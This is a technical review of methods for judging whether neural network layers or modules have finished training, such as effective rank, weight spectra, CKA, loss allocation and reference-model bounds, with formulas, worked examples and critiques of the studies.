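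- Curvature is the average angle by which the path of feature vectors turns from one word to the next.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from the layers of a single model, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar features, so they are not independent cases. The main statistic was the distance correlation, which detects any kind of relation but does not indicate its direction. A developer could not tell from it whether to choose the layer with the highest score or the lowest.

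Lower scores on effective rank and related measures often went with better performance, the opposite of what RankMe would suggest. Prompt entropy applies the entropy formula to the vectors of the words in one text, so it is low when those vectors share a few directions. In Pythia, it dipped in the middle layers, which tended to do best on the tasks, and LiDAR was lowest there too. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across the layers of Llama3-8B. Choosing the layer with the most varied features would therefore have worked poorly for these models.

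### Power laws in the weights

WeightWatcher, an open-source program, scores a layer from its weights alone, without any inputs. For a weight matrix W with N rows, it computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW / N. In a layer with random weights, these fall within a limited range with sharp edges. Training produces some much larger eigenvalues, and in good networks they often form a long tail whose density is close to a power law:

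ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) for λ ≥ λ_min

The program tries different starting points λ_min for the tail and keeps the one with the closest fit. For n eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

As a toy example, a tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives α = 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96, while a tail of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gives about 4.12. A smaller α means a heavier tail, in which a few directions dominate the weights.

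WeightWatcher and α-ReQ define α differently. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−a), α-ReQ's exponent is a and WeightWatcher's is 1 + 1/a, so one goes down as the other goes up.

WeightWatcher's developers interpret an exponent of 2 as ideal, a higher one as a sign that the layer has more to learn, and a lower one as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the layer has adapted too closely to the training examples. They report that 80 to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have exponents between 2 and 6. Above 6 the estimate is uninformative, because too little of the tail is left to fit. The starting point of the fit can also be ambiguous. In one layer of VGG19, an image classifier, two starting points fitted almost equally well but gave different exponents.

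In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to explain why the exponent α should track a layer's quality. They treat the trained layer as a teacher and imagine many student layers with a similar spread of eigenvalues. They define the layer's quality as the average agreement between the students and the teacher, and calculate it with methods from statistical physics. In one version of the theory, quality depends on the largest eigenvalue. The theory makes the link between α and quality plausible but does not fully derive it, because Martin and Hinrichs assume that the logarithm of this eigenvalue is proportional to 1/α. They present this assumption as an illustration based on an observed tendency.

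The theory also adds a new condition for an ideal layer. The eigenvalues in the tail should multiply to 1, or equivalently

Σᵢ ln λᵢ = 0

This gives a second way to decide where the tail begins. Martin and Hinrichs propose that a layer is ideal when α is 2 and this starting point agrees with the one from the power-law fit.

They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. They trained it at learning rates from 1 to 32 times the default, with five random seeds for each. As the rate rose to 16 times the default, the first layer's α fell towards 2 and the test error also fell. At 32 times, α dropped below 2 and the error rose sharply. The two starting points for the tail also moved closer together as α approached 2.

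The experiment supports 2 as a useful value for that layer, but it doesn't support the idea that a value below 2 means overfitting. An overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the training error rose as well, which looks more like the effect of overly large updates. Martin and Hinrichs also describe this state as over-regularisation, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting.

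The second layer's exponent never reached 2, even in the best network. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the first layer mattered more because it held 88% of the weights. This may be right, but they had no separate check on each layer's quality and could compare each exponent only with the accuracy of the whole network.

### Independent evidence on weight statistics

WeightWatcher's developers wrote *SETOL*, so it is not an independent test. It mentions other researchers who found no power law in neural network weights. Martin and Hinrichs reply that those researchers probably did not estimate the exponent and the start of the tail together.

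An independent study tested a different weight statistic, so its results are only indirect evidence about WeightWatcher. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained 108 small language models, varying the model's size, the amount of training text, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay. It computed the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final features into a score for each word in the vocabulary.

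Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million weights and almost the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Training settings explained much of this variation. Increasing the batch size consistently raised the rank, but the loss first fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay.

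The study also tested a claim that low rank causes small models to deteriorate late in training. Pythia-14M deteriorates, and its effective rank drops sharply at the same time. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of the same size with nearly the same design, and it showed neither problem. When they trained it with smaller batches and less text, its rank fell much lower but its loss still did not get worse, so low rank alone is not enough to cause the deterioration.

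In their results, effective rank did reveal a weakness in some small models that the ordinary loss did not show. These models, with 4 million weights, had a good loss but an extremely low effective rank, and compressing them to fewer bits per weight severely reduced their performance. The relation was less consistent in larger models.

### How evenly a module's units respond

The Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator (OUI) uses activations but ignores their size. It records only whether each unit's value is positive just before its nonlinear function, such as ReLU. Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *OUI as a Structural Observable*, define it for a batch of B inputs. If unit j is positive for sⱼ of them, the smaller group has

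uⱼ = min(sⱼ, B − sⱼ)

inputs. For a layer with d units,

OUI = (1/d) Σⱼ uⱼ / ⌊B/2⌋

where ⌊B/2⌋ is half the batch, rounded down. With eight inputs, a unit that is positive for four of them contributes 4/4 = 1. A unit that is positive for only one contributes 1/4, and one that is positive for all eight contributes 0. A layer of these three units has an OUI of about 0.42. The score is high when many units divide the inputs evenly and low when most respond to all inputs in the same way.

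The 2026 paper brings together earlier experiments by the same group. In one, the team trained DenseNet, an image classifier, with seven strengths of weight decay. About 15% of the way through training, the OUI curves had already separated enough to make it possible to predict which strengths would lead to underfitting or overfitting. Another experiment used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict rewards. OUI distinguished good learning rates from bad ones early in training. Good critics had intermediate OUI values, while good actors tended to have higher ones.

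So no single OUI value is ideal, even for two networks that train together on the same problem. A high value doesn't prove that a unit has learned anything, since a unit with random weights also divides inputs evenly if the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero. To use the score, a developer needs to know which range has worked before for that kind of module.

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues propose that OUI could identify failing runs early in the pretraining of very large models. They also suggest using it in benchmarks and as the basis for a theory of training. The paper has no experiments on large-model pretraining, and it acknowledges that OUI may need a new definition for networks without ReLU-like activation functions. If a program adjusts training to reach a target OUI, the score may improve without the network learning any better.

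### Scores that change when the network's function does not

In the earlier two-feature network, rescaling one feature cut the effective rank from 2 to about 1.06 without changing any output. The same rescaling also changes weight statistics. The eigenvalues of WᵀW for the network's backbone differ by a factor of about 7 before the rescaling and about 10,000 after it. WeightWatcher's exponent depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, so rescaling one feature can change it too, although multiplying the whole matrix by one number cannot.

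OUI avoids this problem in ReLU networks. Multiplying a unit's value by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so two networks that differ only by this kind of rescaling have the same OUI.

Differences in scale also arise in real models. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the features of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 features per token. Halfway through the network, a single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance. Wang compared RankMe with another common form of effective rank, which uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead of singular values:

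| Features of the middle layer | RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| As the model produces them | 120.13 | 1.06 |
| With every token's vector scaled to the same length | 718.24 | 308.96 |

Both rows use the same model. The columns differ mainly because covariance eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of singular values, which gives the largest direction more weight. In the earlier example with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, squaring lowers the effective rank from 1.18 to about 1.003. Some papers call the covariance version RankMe, so a published value is hard to interpret without its exact formula.

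The score also depends on the inputs. Skean and colleagues found that repeating words in a text sharply lowered the entropy of Pythia's middle layers, and that random words raised the entropy of its first layers. A fair comparison of checkpoints therefore needs the same inputs, normalisation and formula.

### More directions in a worse model

Even with all of this held constant, a seriously damaged model can have a higher effective rank. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B on general instructions for 300 updates, then continued from that checkpoint for another 600 updates in four ways. One run kept the same setup, one used a learning rate 15 times higher, one repeated the same eight examples, and one switched to school mathematics with a learning rate 8 times higher. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with both losses measured on text outside the training set. Centred RankMe subtracts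 the average feature vector before computing the effective rank.

| Further training | Loss on instructions | Loss on mathematics | RankMe | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.54 | 1.38 | 755.4 | 812.8 |
| High learning rate | 3.23 | 2.25 | 761.1 | 804.2 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.23 | 2.63 | 854.9 | 881.6 |
| Mathematics | 2.98 | 1.10 | 769.2 | 817.0 |

The model that repeated eight examples was the worst on both kinds of text but had by far the highest rank, so someone who expected damage to reduce the rank would have judged it the healthiest. With the high learning rate, RankMe rose in two of the three runs, while centred RankMe fell in all three. Centring can therefore reverse the conclusion, and papers often don't report whether they used it.

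The last row raises a different difficulty, because a single number cannot describe both an improvement and a decline. Training on mathematics made the model better at mathematics and worse at handling other instructions, while the rank rose slightly.

Wang also built an alarm that monitored five such statistics for movement in either direction. It detected all three harmful kinds of training within 60 updates, but it gave a warning before the loss on held-out text did in only one of nine tests, by 10 updates. For a language model, this loss needs no labels either, because the correct next word is already in the text. The alarm also went off falsely in all three tests on normal training. The statistics did help distinguish the kinds of damage, since centred RankMe rose with repeated examples and initially fell in most of the other harmful runs. These results come from one small model and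 may not hold for larger ones.

### The rise and fall of effective rank during pretraining

Effective rank also moves in both directions during successful training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it at many checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with public training histories. They used the covariance version, on the last layer's vector for the last token of each text. The loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases:

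1. During warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing, the rank fell rapidly. The models produced repetitive text that had little to do with the context.
2. The rank then rose to two or three times its low point. The models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally the rank fell again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, made most of its gains in this phase.

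A value from partway up the rise therefore recurs on the way down, when the model is considerably better. The direction of change helps tell these two checkpoints apart, but it is not fully reliable, because OLMo-2 7B had further rises and falls late in training. The network's inner layers followed the same pattern, so measuring an earlier module does not remove the ambiguity.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a very small linear model. The final fall in rank happened only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer features than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some words are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is larger than the feature vector. The small model separated the common classes first. The rare classes separated later and had to share directions already in use, so the rank fell as the model learned them.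 In the full-sized models, the link between the phases and the models' abilities is only a correlation.

Another of their experiments suggests that the directions with the most variance may not matter most. They removed the top 10 from Pythia-1B's features, and its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those 10, accuracy fell to 22.5%. Yet these directions have the greatest influence on the covariance version of effective rank, so a module could lose them and get a very different score while doing this task just as well.

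The rank kept changing after pretraining. In a version of Llama 3.1 called Tülu, it rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before within 16 attempts but fewer within 256, so whether the fall in rank accompanied an improvement depends on the number of attempts allowed.

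## How can one tell whether a layer has finished training?

No single test can tell, because "finished" has at least three meanings. The layer may have stopped changing. It may be as good as it can be while the layers around it stay as they are. Or more training may no longer help whoever uses the layer later. Each meaning needs its own measurements:

| Meaning of "finished" | Possible signals |
|---|---|
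| The layer has stopped changing | Similarity of its features between checkpoints; its share of each fall in the loss |
| It is the best possible with its current neighbours | Refitting layers one at a time; the gradient at the head |
| More training would not help later use | Fine-tuning several checkpoints; adding noise to the weights |

A layer can stop changing, and be the best possible given the other layers, while the network's loss is still far from its minimum. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each computes w₂w₁x and should output 1 when x is 1, so its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². If both weights are 0, both derivatives of the loss are 0, so training changes neither weight. Each weight is also the best possible given the other, since changing only one leaves the output at 0. Yet the loss is 1, and setting both weights to 1 would reduce it to 0.

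### Comparing a layer with its final state

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) studied when layers stop changing by comparing each layer during training with the same layer at the end. They ran the same images through both checkpoints and kept the directions that accounted for 99% of the variation in each set of features. They then found the linear combinations of the two sets that correlated most strongly and averaged the correlations. In two small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the layers nearest the input settled first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones.

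Raghu and colleagues used this order to save computation. In their method, Freeze Training, layer k of a K-layer network stops training after a fraction k/K of the run. With ten layers, the first trains for 10% of the run and the average layer for 55%. The backward pass gets shorter as more layers are frozen. Accuracy on new images also seemed to improve, and the team compared this effect to early stopping with a separate stopping time for each layer. But the schedule is fixed in advance, so the method doesn't check whether a layer has settled before freezing it.

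Later studies mostly use linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a measure from 2019. Let X and Y hold the layer's features at two checkpoints, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is equivalent to making a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs at each checkpoint and comparing the two tables. The result is 1 if the tables match up to a constant factor. Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference.

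Rescaling one feature can change CKA. In the earlier two-feature network, multiplying one feature by 100 left every output unchanged, but CKA between the original and rescaled versions is only about 0.71 if the two features originally vary independently and equally. SVCCA would give 1, because rescaling features, or mixing them in any other invertible linear way, doesn't affect its correlation step.

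*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) applied CKA to Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Earlier layers settled first at every size, and larger models settled sooner. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state in the largest model was about 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for the attention parts. In the two smallest models it was around 0.5.

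*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) examined three of the smaller Pythia models with a different measure. For each layer, it builds a dictionary of feature vectors from which it can approximate the layer's other vectors, then compares the dictionaries. The dictionaries of the first two layers became stable only in the last third of training. Freeze Training would freeze the first two layers of a 12-layer model after 8% and 17% of the run, which looks much too early for models like these.

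A curve that compares a layer with its final state always ends at 1, even if the run stopped halfway, because the last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. Ending at 1 therefore doesn't show that the layer has finished training. Most runs also reduce the learning rate towards the end, so a layer may stop changing because its updates have become tiny. In the memory experiment described earlier, many networks that failed under one schedule succeeded when their updates shrank more slowly.

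It is also unclear how high the similarity must be for a layer to count as finished. Diehl Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, but a layer at 0.45 may still change a great deal.

### When CKA is misleading

A single unusual input can ruin the comparison. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when one point moves far from the others and everything else stays the same. If x̂ is the original feature vector of that point, among n in total, then CKA between the original and changed sets approaches

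1/(n − 1) × (‖x̂‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where D is a form of effective rank. Suppose there are 10,001 inputs, D is 100, and x̂ has an average squared length. CKA then falls towards 1/10,000 × 1 × 10 = 0.001, although 10,000 of the 10,001 vectors have not moved.

If the next layer gives no weight to the direction in which the point moved, the network's output stays the same. An outlier that appears late in training could therefore make a settled layer look as if it were still changing.

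CKA can also miss changes that matter. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ding and others in which removing directions with little variance significantly lowered probe accuracy but barely changed CKA. This should be a particular concern for language models. In the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, nearly all the variance lies along one direction, so CKA would mostly measure whether that direction had changed.

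Using too few inputs makes CKA too high. Two unrelated sets of d random features, measured on n inputs, have a CKA of roughly d/(n + d). With 768 features, that is about 0.75 for 256 inputs and about 0.03 for 25,000. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports an extreme case, a CKA of 0.98 between randomly initialised blocks of GPT-2 Small and trained blocks of GPT-2 Large.

Part of the overestimate comes from comparing each input with itself. A debiased version of CKA removes these self-comparisons, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that it corrects the overestimate effectively. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead calibrates the score against random permutations of the data. The calibrated scores closely match those of debiased CKA, and the method also works for similarity measures that have no debiasing formula.

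Even an accurate similarity score needs a baseline, because networks with similar designs can have similar features before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems. The average similarity (CKA) between pairs of models was 0.864 when they were randomly initialised and 0.612 when they were trained. Someone tracking a layer should therefore report how similar the untrained layer was to the final one.

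### Dividing each fall in the loss among the layers

A layer can keep changing without doing anything useful, so another approach is to measure how much its changes lower the loss. Uber's *Introducing LCA* (2019) describes a method for this, Loss Change Allocation. If an update changes weight θᵢ by Δθᵢ, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ

Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss, and a layer's share is the sum of its weights' shares. For example, if the loss falls from 1.85 to 1.84, the shares of three layers might be −0.014, +0.006 and −0.002. The first and third layers lowered the loss, while the second raised it. The full method corrects for curvature so that the shares add up to the real change. It uses the loss on the whole training set, so it requires a lot of computation for large networks.

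Uber's researchers applied it to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. At a typical update, only 50.7% of the weights moved in a direction that lowered the loss. In all ten runs, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole.

The researchers froze each of these two layers at its initial weights to test whether it should have trained at all. Freezing the last layer lowered the final loss, but freezing the first did not, because the other layers then helped less. A layer's share therefore doesn't measure how much worse the network would do if the layer stopped training.

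The last layer seems to have done harm because it lagged behind the others. The optimizer used momentum, which averages recent gradients and so delays each layer's response by about nine updates. Shortening this delay for the last layer alone improved its share almost proportionally. So a layer with a bad share may need a different optimizer setting rather than an end to its training.

Loss Change Allocation also found that different layers often made their biggest improvements on the same class of images at the same training update. This is consistent with the finding that early layers settle first, because that finding concerns a whole run rather than single updates.

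### Refitting the layers one at a time

Neither similarity nor a share of the loss indicates whether a better version of the layer exists. Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, try to find out by building one. They call the resulting losses YES bounds. For a language model, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the model at its current checkpoint. Run a small set of training texts through it and save the output of every layer.
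2. Start a second model, the reference, with the same word embeddings and the same number of layers or fewer.
3. Train the reference's first layer alone until its output is close to one of the saved outputs, by minimising the squared difference.
4. Freeze that layer and train the next one on its output, again towards a saved output. Repeat for the remaining layers.
5. Train a new output head on the ordinary next-word loss, with all the reference's layers frozen.
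6. Compare the reference's loss with that of the original model.

Different choices of targets produce different references. For a four-layer model, [1, 2, 3, 4] means each layer copies its counterpart in the original model. With [3, 3, 3, 4], the first three layers all have the output of the original's third layer as their target. At each epoch, the reported bound is the lowest loss the reference has reached so far.

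If the reference has a lower loss than the original model, better weights exist, so the original is not optimal on that loss. A higher loss shows only that the original is better than this particular reference. For low-precision fully connected networks, Eamaz and colleagues deliberately make the reference imperfect by rounding its weights only after the fit. Such a weak reference can expose very poor training, but outperforming it is only weak evidence that training has finished.

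The first tests of the method used two four-layer models trained on a small sample of Wikipedia text. One had a design like LLaMA's and was compared with eight two-layer references. By epoch 15, it had beaten all but [1, 4], in which one layer copied layer 1 and the other went straight to the output of layer 4. The second model had a design like GPT-2's and matched its references' loss after about 200 epochs.

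The larger experiment fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 layers, while restricting many of its weights to two or three possible values. In a run with three values, the model took about 500 epochs to beat six of the eight five-layer references, and the reference [1, 2, 26, 26, 26] stayed close to it until training converged at 3,000 epochs. With two values, the model's loss levelled off without beating the strongest 26-layer references. Someone looking only at that loss curve might have thought the model had little left to gain.

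This is useful evidence that the training could have gone better, but it doesn't identify a faulty layer, because the procedure refits every layer and the head. In the best reference in one run, 23 layers all had the final layer's output as their target, from which Eamaz and colleagues infer that most of the middle layers were nearly redundant. This doesn't follow, because the reference still had 26 layers, and those 23 may have produced the final features together.

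The small data sets are another limitation. In the four-layer experiments, the saved texts made up one batch, and each reference layer trained for only six steps. For the LLaMA-like model, one batch was eight sequences of 32 tokens, 256 in total. With so little data and training, a reference layer may lose the comparison only because it was badly fitted.

Eamaz and colleagues suggest that developers could stop training once the model matches its best reference. But in two of their OpenLLaMA runs, the loss kept falling for hundreds or thousands of epochs after that point, so this rule may stop training too early. The references also copy the current model, so they tend to improve when it does. In one run, their loss even fell temporarily when the model's did. The two curves may therefore agree mainly because of the copying, whether or not the layers have finished training.

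### The gradient at the head

A much cheaper signal is the size of the gradient for the head's weights. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose using it to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. For a linear head followed by softmax, a batch of B examples gives

G = (1/B)(P − Y)Zᵀ

where the columns of P are the predicted probabilities, those of Y are the correct answers (1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere), and those of Z are the features. The score is ‖G‖, and lower is supposed to be better. It needs only one batch, but that batch must have labels.

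With a single example, G is the matrix (p − y)zᵀ, whose entries are (p_c − y_c)z_j. Its squared norm is

Σ_c Σ_j (p_c − y_c)² z_j² = ‖p − y‖² ‖z‖²

so the score is exactly ‖p − y‖ · ‖z‖, the output error multiplied by the length of the feature vector. The error part is already visible in the network's predictions.

The length of the feature vector, which affects the score, can be arbitrary. In the earlier two-feature network, the features (3, 4) led to class scores of 7 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. If the first class is correct, the head-gradient norm is 0.0095 times the feature vector's length of 5, or about 0.047. If the first feature is multiplied by 100 and the head compensates, the predictions stay the same, but the norm rises to about 2.84. Wu and Summa propose dividing the score by the size of the features or of the head's weights. That would remove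 the effect of multiplying all the features by one number, but not the effect of rescaling just one of them.

Gradients from individual examples can also cancel when averaged over many examples. If the head trains to convergence on poor features, without weight decay, its average gradient over the training set approaches zero even though many predictions are wrong. A small average gradient is then a sign that the head has converged, but it doesn't show whether the backbone is good.

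In Wu and Summa's experiments on 25 ImageNet classifiers, the score tended to fall as accuracy rose, with an average correlation of −0.845. But a strong correlation over a whole run doesn't guarantee a good choice of checkpoint near its end. With the same settings for seven architectures, the selected checkpoint was on average 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best one in the final stretch of training. Tuning the settings for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.12 points, a result Wu and Summa describe as optimistic.

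For image-generating diffusion models, the relation was reversed, and larger gradients tended to go with better images. Wu and Summa call all these experiments illustrative and warn that the score is unreliable for comparing different families of networks. On this evidence, the score is mainly a way to monitor output error with little compute.

### Learning that continues while the training loss is flat

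More training may still help even after every training signal has levelled off. The clearest example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. The standard case is modular addition, where the network must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that some of these networks compute the answer using trigonometric identities, and that this mechanism grows gradually while test accuracy stays near chance. Accuracy can fail to reflect such progress because it does not change when the right answer moves from the network's twentieth choice to its second.

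In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured this progress in 20 small networks that learned addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a range they chose in advance, every network got all its training examples right, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same updates, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

The first of two internal measures is the share of the hidden features' variation that remains after averaging each feature over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 as the features came to depend more on a + b. The absolute value is hard to interpret, because even an ideal network of a related type scores only 0.4.

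For the other measure, they fitted a new linear head to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. This head reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own head did. So the hidden layer was already useful while the complete network's output still looked poor.

The training method helped produce this effect because each update, apart from weight decay, had a fixed length no matter how small the gradient was. The weights could therefore keep moving while the loss was flat. In a small transformer trained in a similar way, accuracy on new pairs approached 100% while the training loss rose.

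Such measures are harder to use as an early warning. The trigonometric measure came from analysing a finished network and was then applied to its earlier checkpoints. The measure in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) likewise depends on knowing the correct rule, in this case a checkerboard pattern. General statistics such as the size of the weights don't require this knowledge, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that they usually shift only when the network starts to generalise, or afterwards.

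Grokking may also be rare outside such tasks. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it with other kinds of data only by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Grokking shows that a network can make progress while its training loss is flat, but it is not a good reason to expect a late jump in an ordinary network's performance.

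### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Conversely, a model can keep improving on its own while becoming a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so an unsuitable rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

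The result depended on the task and the model. When the team instead fine-tuned OLMo-1B to process images, its score on image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, but its performance on some text tasks got worse. They saw no such harm in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. At first the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy version improved too. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy version got worse.

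One possible explanation is the curvature of the loss. Near the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so if fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d in a direction with curvature κ, the pretraining loss rises by about ½κd². For d = 0.1, the rise is 0.05 if the curvature is 10 and 0.25 if it is 50. A checkpoint that starts with a slightly lower pretraining loss but much higher curvature can therefore have a higher pretraining loss than the other checkpoint after fine-tuning.

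*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the high curvature to the falling learning rate. On a simple loss ½κw², an update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηκ)w, which shrinks only if κ is below 2/η. A high learning rate thus keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and lowering the rate allows training to enter them. In SmolLM3-3B, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. The damage from fine-tuning increased at the same time, and fine-tuning changed the features more at the four layers measured. Rofin et al. measured this change by the angles between the main feature directions, because CKA was too noisy.

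Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove causation. The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained longer were nevertheless more fragile.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the harm can be prevented by an optimizer designed to find weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on program code raised the original loss by about 0.1, instead of 0.5 with ordinary training, for the same performance on code. The model's loss before fine-tuning was no better than with ordinary training. On OLMo-2-1B, using this optimizer only for a final 50 billion tokens reduced the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

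Watts and colleagues also varied how long the learning rate took to fall at the end of pretraining. The loss before fine-tuning was lowest when the fall lasted 20% of the run, but the model tolerated fine-tuning on code best when it lasted only 5%, the shortest period they tried. The best point to stop pretraining therefore depends on how the model will be trained or used next. A developer who plans to fine-tune should save several checkpoints, including some from before the learning rate falls, and try the planned fine-tuning on each.

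## Can a second network be trained to grade a module's maturity?

Researchers have built networks that grade a module's features, and the grades tend to rise during training. It is much less certain that the grades measure that module's state, because training time and the whole network's score could explain most of the published results. The main attempts are four papers from 2024 and 2025 by the Tsinghua University group that proposed the idea of training maturity.

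### Why grade modules separately?

In *Hierarchical and Decoupled BEV Perception Learning Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2024) plan a library of 39 reusable modules for driving software, ranging from camera backbones to heads that detect lanes. Carmakers would assemble a detector by dragging modules into place in a graphical program, then fine-tune it on their own data.

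The prototype offers two backbones (ResNet-50 or the larger VoVNet), two ways to transfer image features to the bird's-eye view (SCA or GKT) and two ways to add information from earlier moments (TSA or RCF). That makes eight possible detectors, with names such as Res50-SCA-TSA. All eight use the same detection head design.

Dai and colleagues trained the eight detectors together. After every three epochs, they averaged each module's weights across all the detectors that contained it and copied the average back into those detectors. They repeated this for eight rounds. After fine-tuning, all eight detectors scored 0.4 to 4.7 NDS points higher than with ordinary training.

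A library like this needs grades for its parts. Four detectors use the ResNet-50 backbone, each with a different NDS value, and none of these values measures the backbone alone. The group has identified a real problem, whether or not its grading methods solve it.

### FMCE-Net: recognising the phase of training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced the first method, FMCE-Net, in 2024 for image classifiers. To train a grading network, they needed feature maps with known grades. Nobody knows the true maturity of a backbone, so they took the grades from the loss curve of the whole classifier:

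1. Train a classifier and record its loss.
2. Smooth the loss curve, and use a threshold to decide where training has converged.
3. Divide the fall in the loss up to that point into ten phases of equal size on a logarithmic scale.
4. Freeze the backbone at one checkpoint for each phase, run images through it, and label every feature map with the phase number.
5. Train a small convolutional network, FMCE-Net, to name the phase from a feature map.

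If the loss starts at L₀ and converges at L₁₀, phase k corresponds to a loss of

Lₖ = L₀ (L₁₀ / L₀)^(k/10)

Suppose the loss falls from 2.3, which is about what a ten-class classifier gets by guessing, to 0.023. Each phase then multiplies the loss by about 0.63, so the loss is 0.23 at phase 5. It falls by 2.07 over the first five phases and by only 0.207 over the last five, so the scale gives the small late improvements as many phases as the large early ones.

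FMCE-Net identified the correct phase for 97.5% of the test maps on average, compared with 10% for guessing. But the test maps came from the same ten checkpoints as the training maps. FMCE-Net may therefore have learned to recognise those ten sets of weights, which is a much easier task than judging maturity.

For example, suppose that in the feature map, channel 17 (one feature across all image positions) averages 0.31 at the fourth checkpoint and 0.36 at the fifth. A grading network could tell the two checkpoints apart with a cut-off of 0.335, even if no later module uses that channel. In another training run with different starting weights, channel 17 would probably represent something else and the cut-off would be useless.

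Indirect evidence suggests that networks leave such signatures. In *Logits are predictive of network type*, Borji (2022) trained a classifier that could tell, well above chance, which of nine image networks had produced a given list of class scores. Similar classifiers could distinguish three small digit networks that differed only in their activation function. However, little of this ability transferred to the same network designs with different weights. Borji compared designs rather than checkpoints, but a feature map contains far more numbers than a list of class scores, so it has more room for a signature.

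Recognising a training stage also differs from measuring a particular ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a probe could tell early checkpoints of a language model from late ones using the model's activations at the output. But a probe for a certain arithmetic error in the model's reasoning steps scored about the same at all 13 checkpoints, between 0.798 and 0.840 (0.5 is chance).

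Even if FMCE-Net worked on new runs, its labels would still describe the whole network. If a classifier's backbone stays frozen at random weights while only the head trains, the loss falls, so the method assigns the backbone's feature maps to later and later phases, even though the maps are identical throughout.

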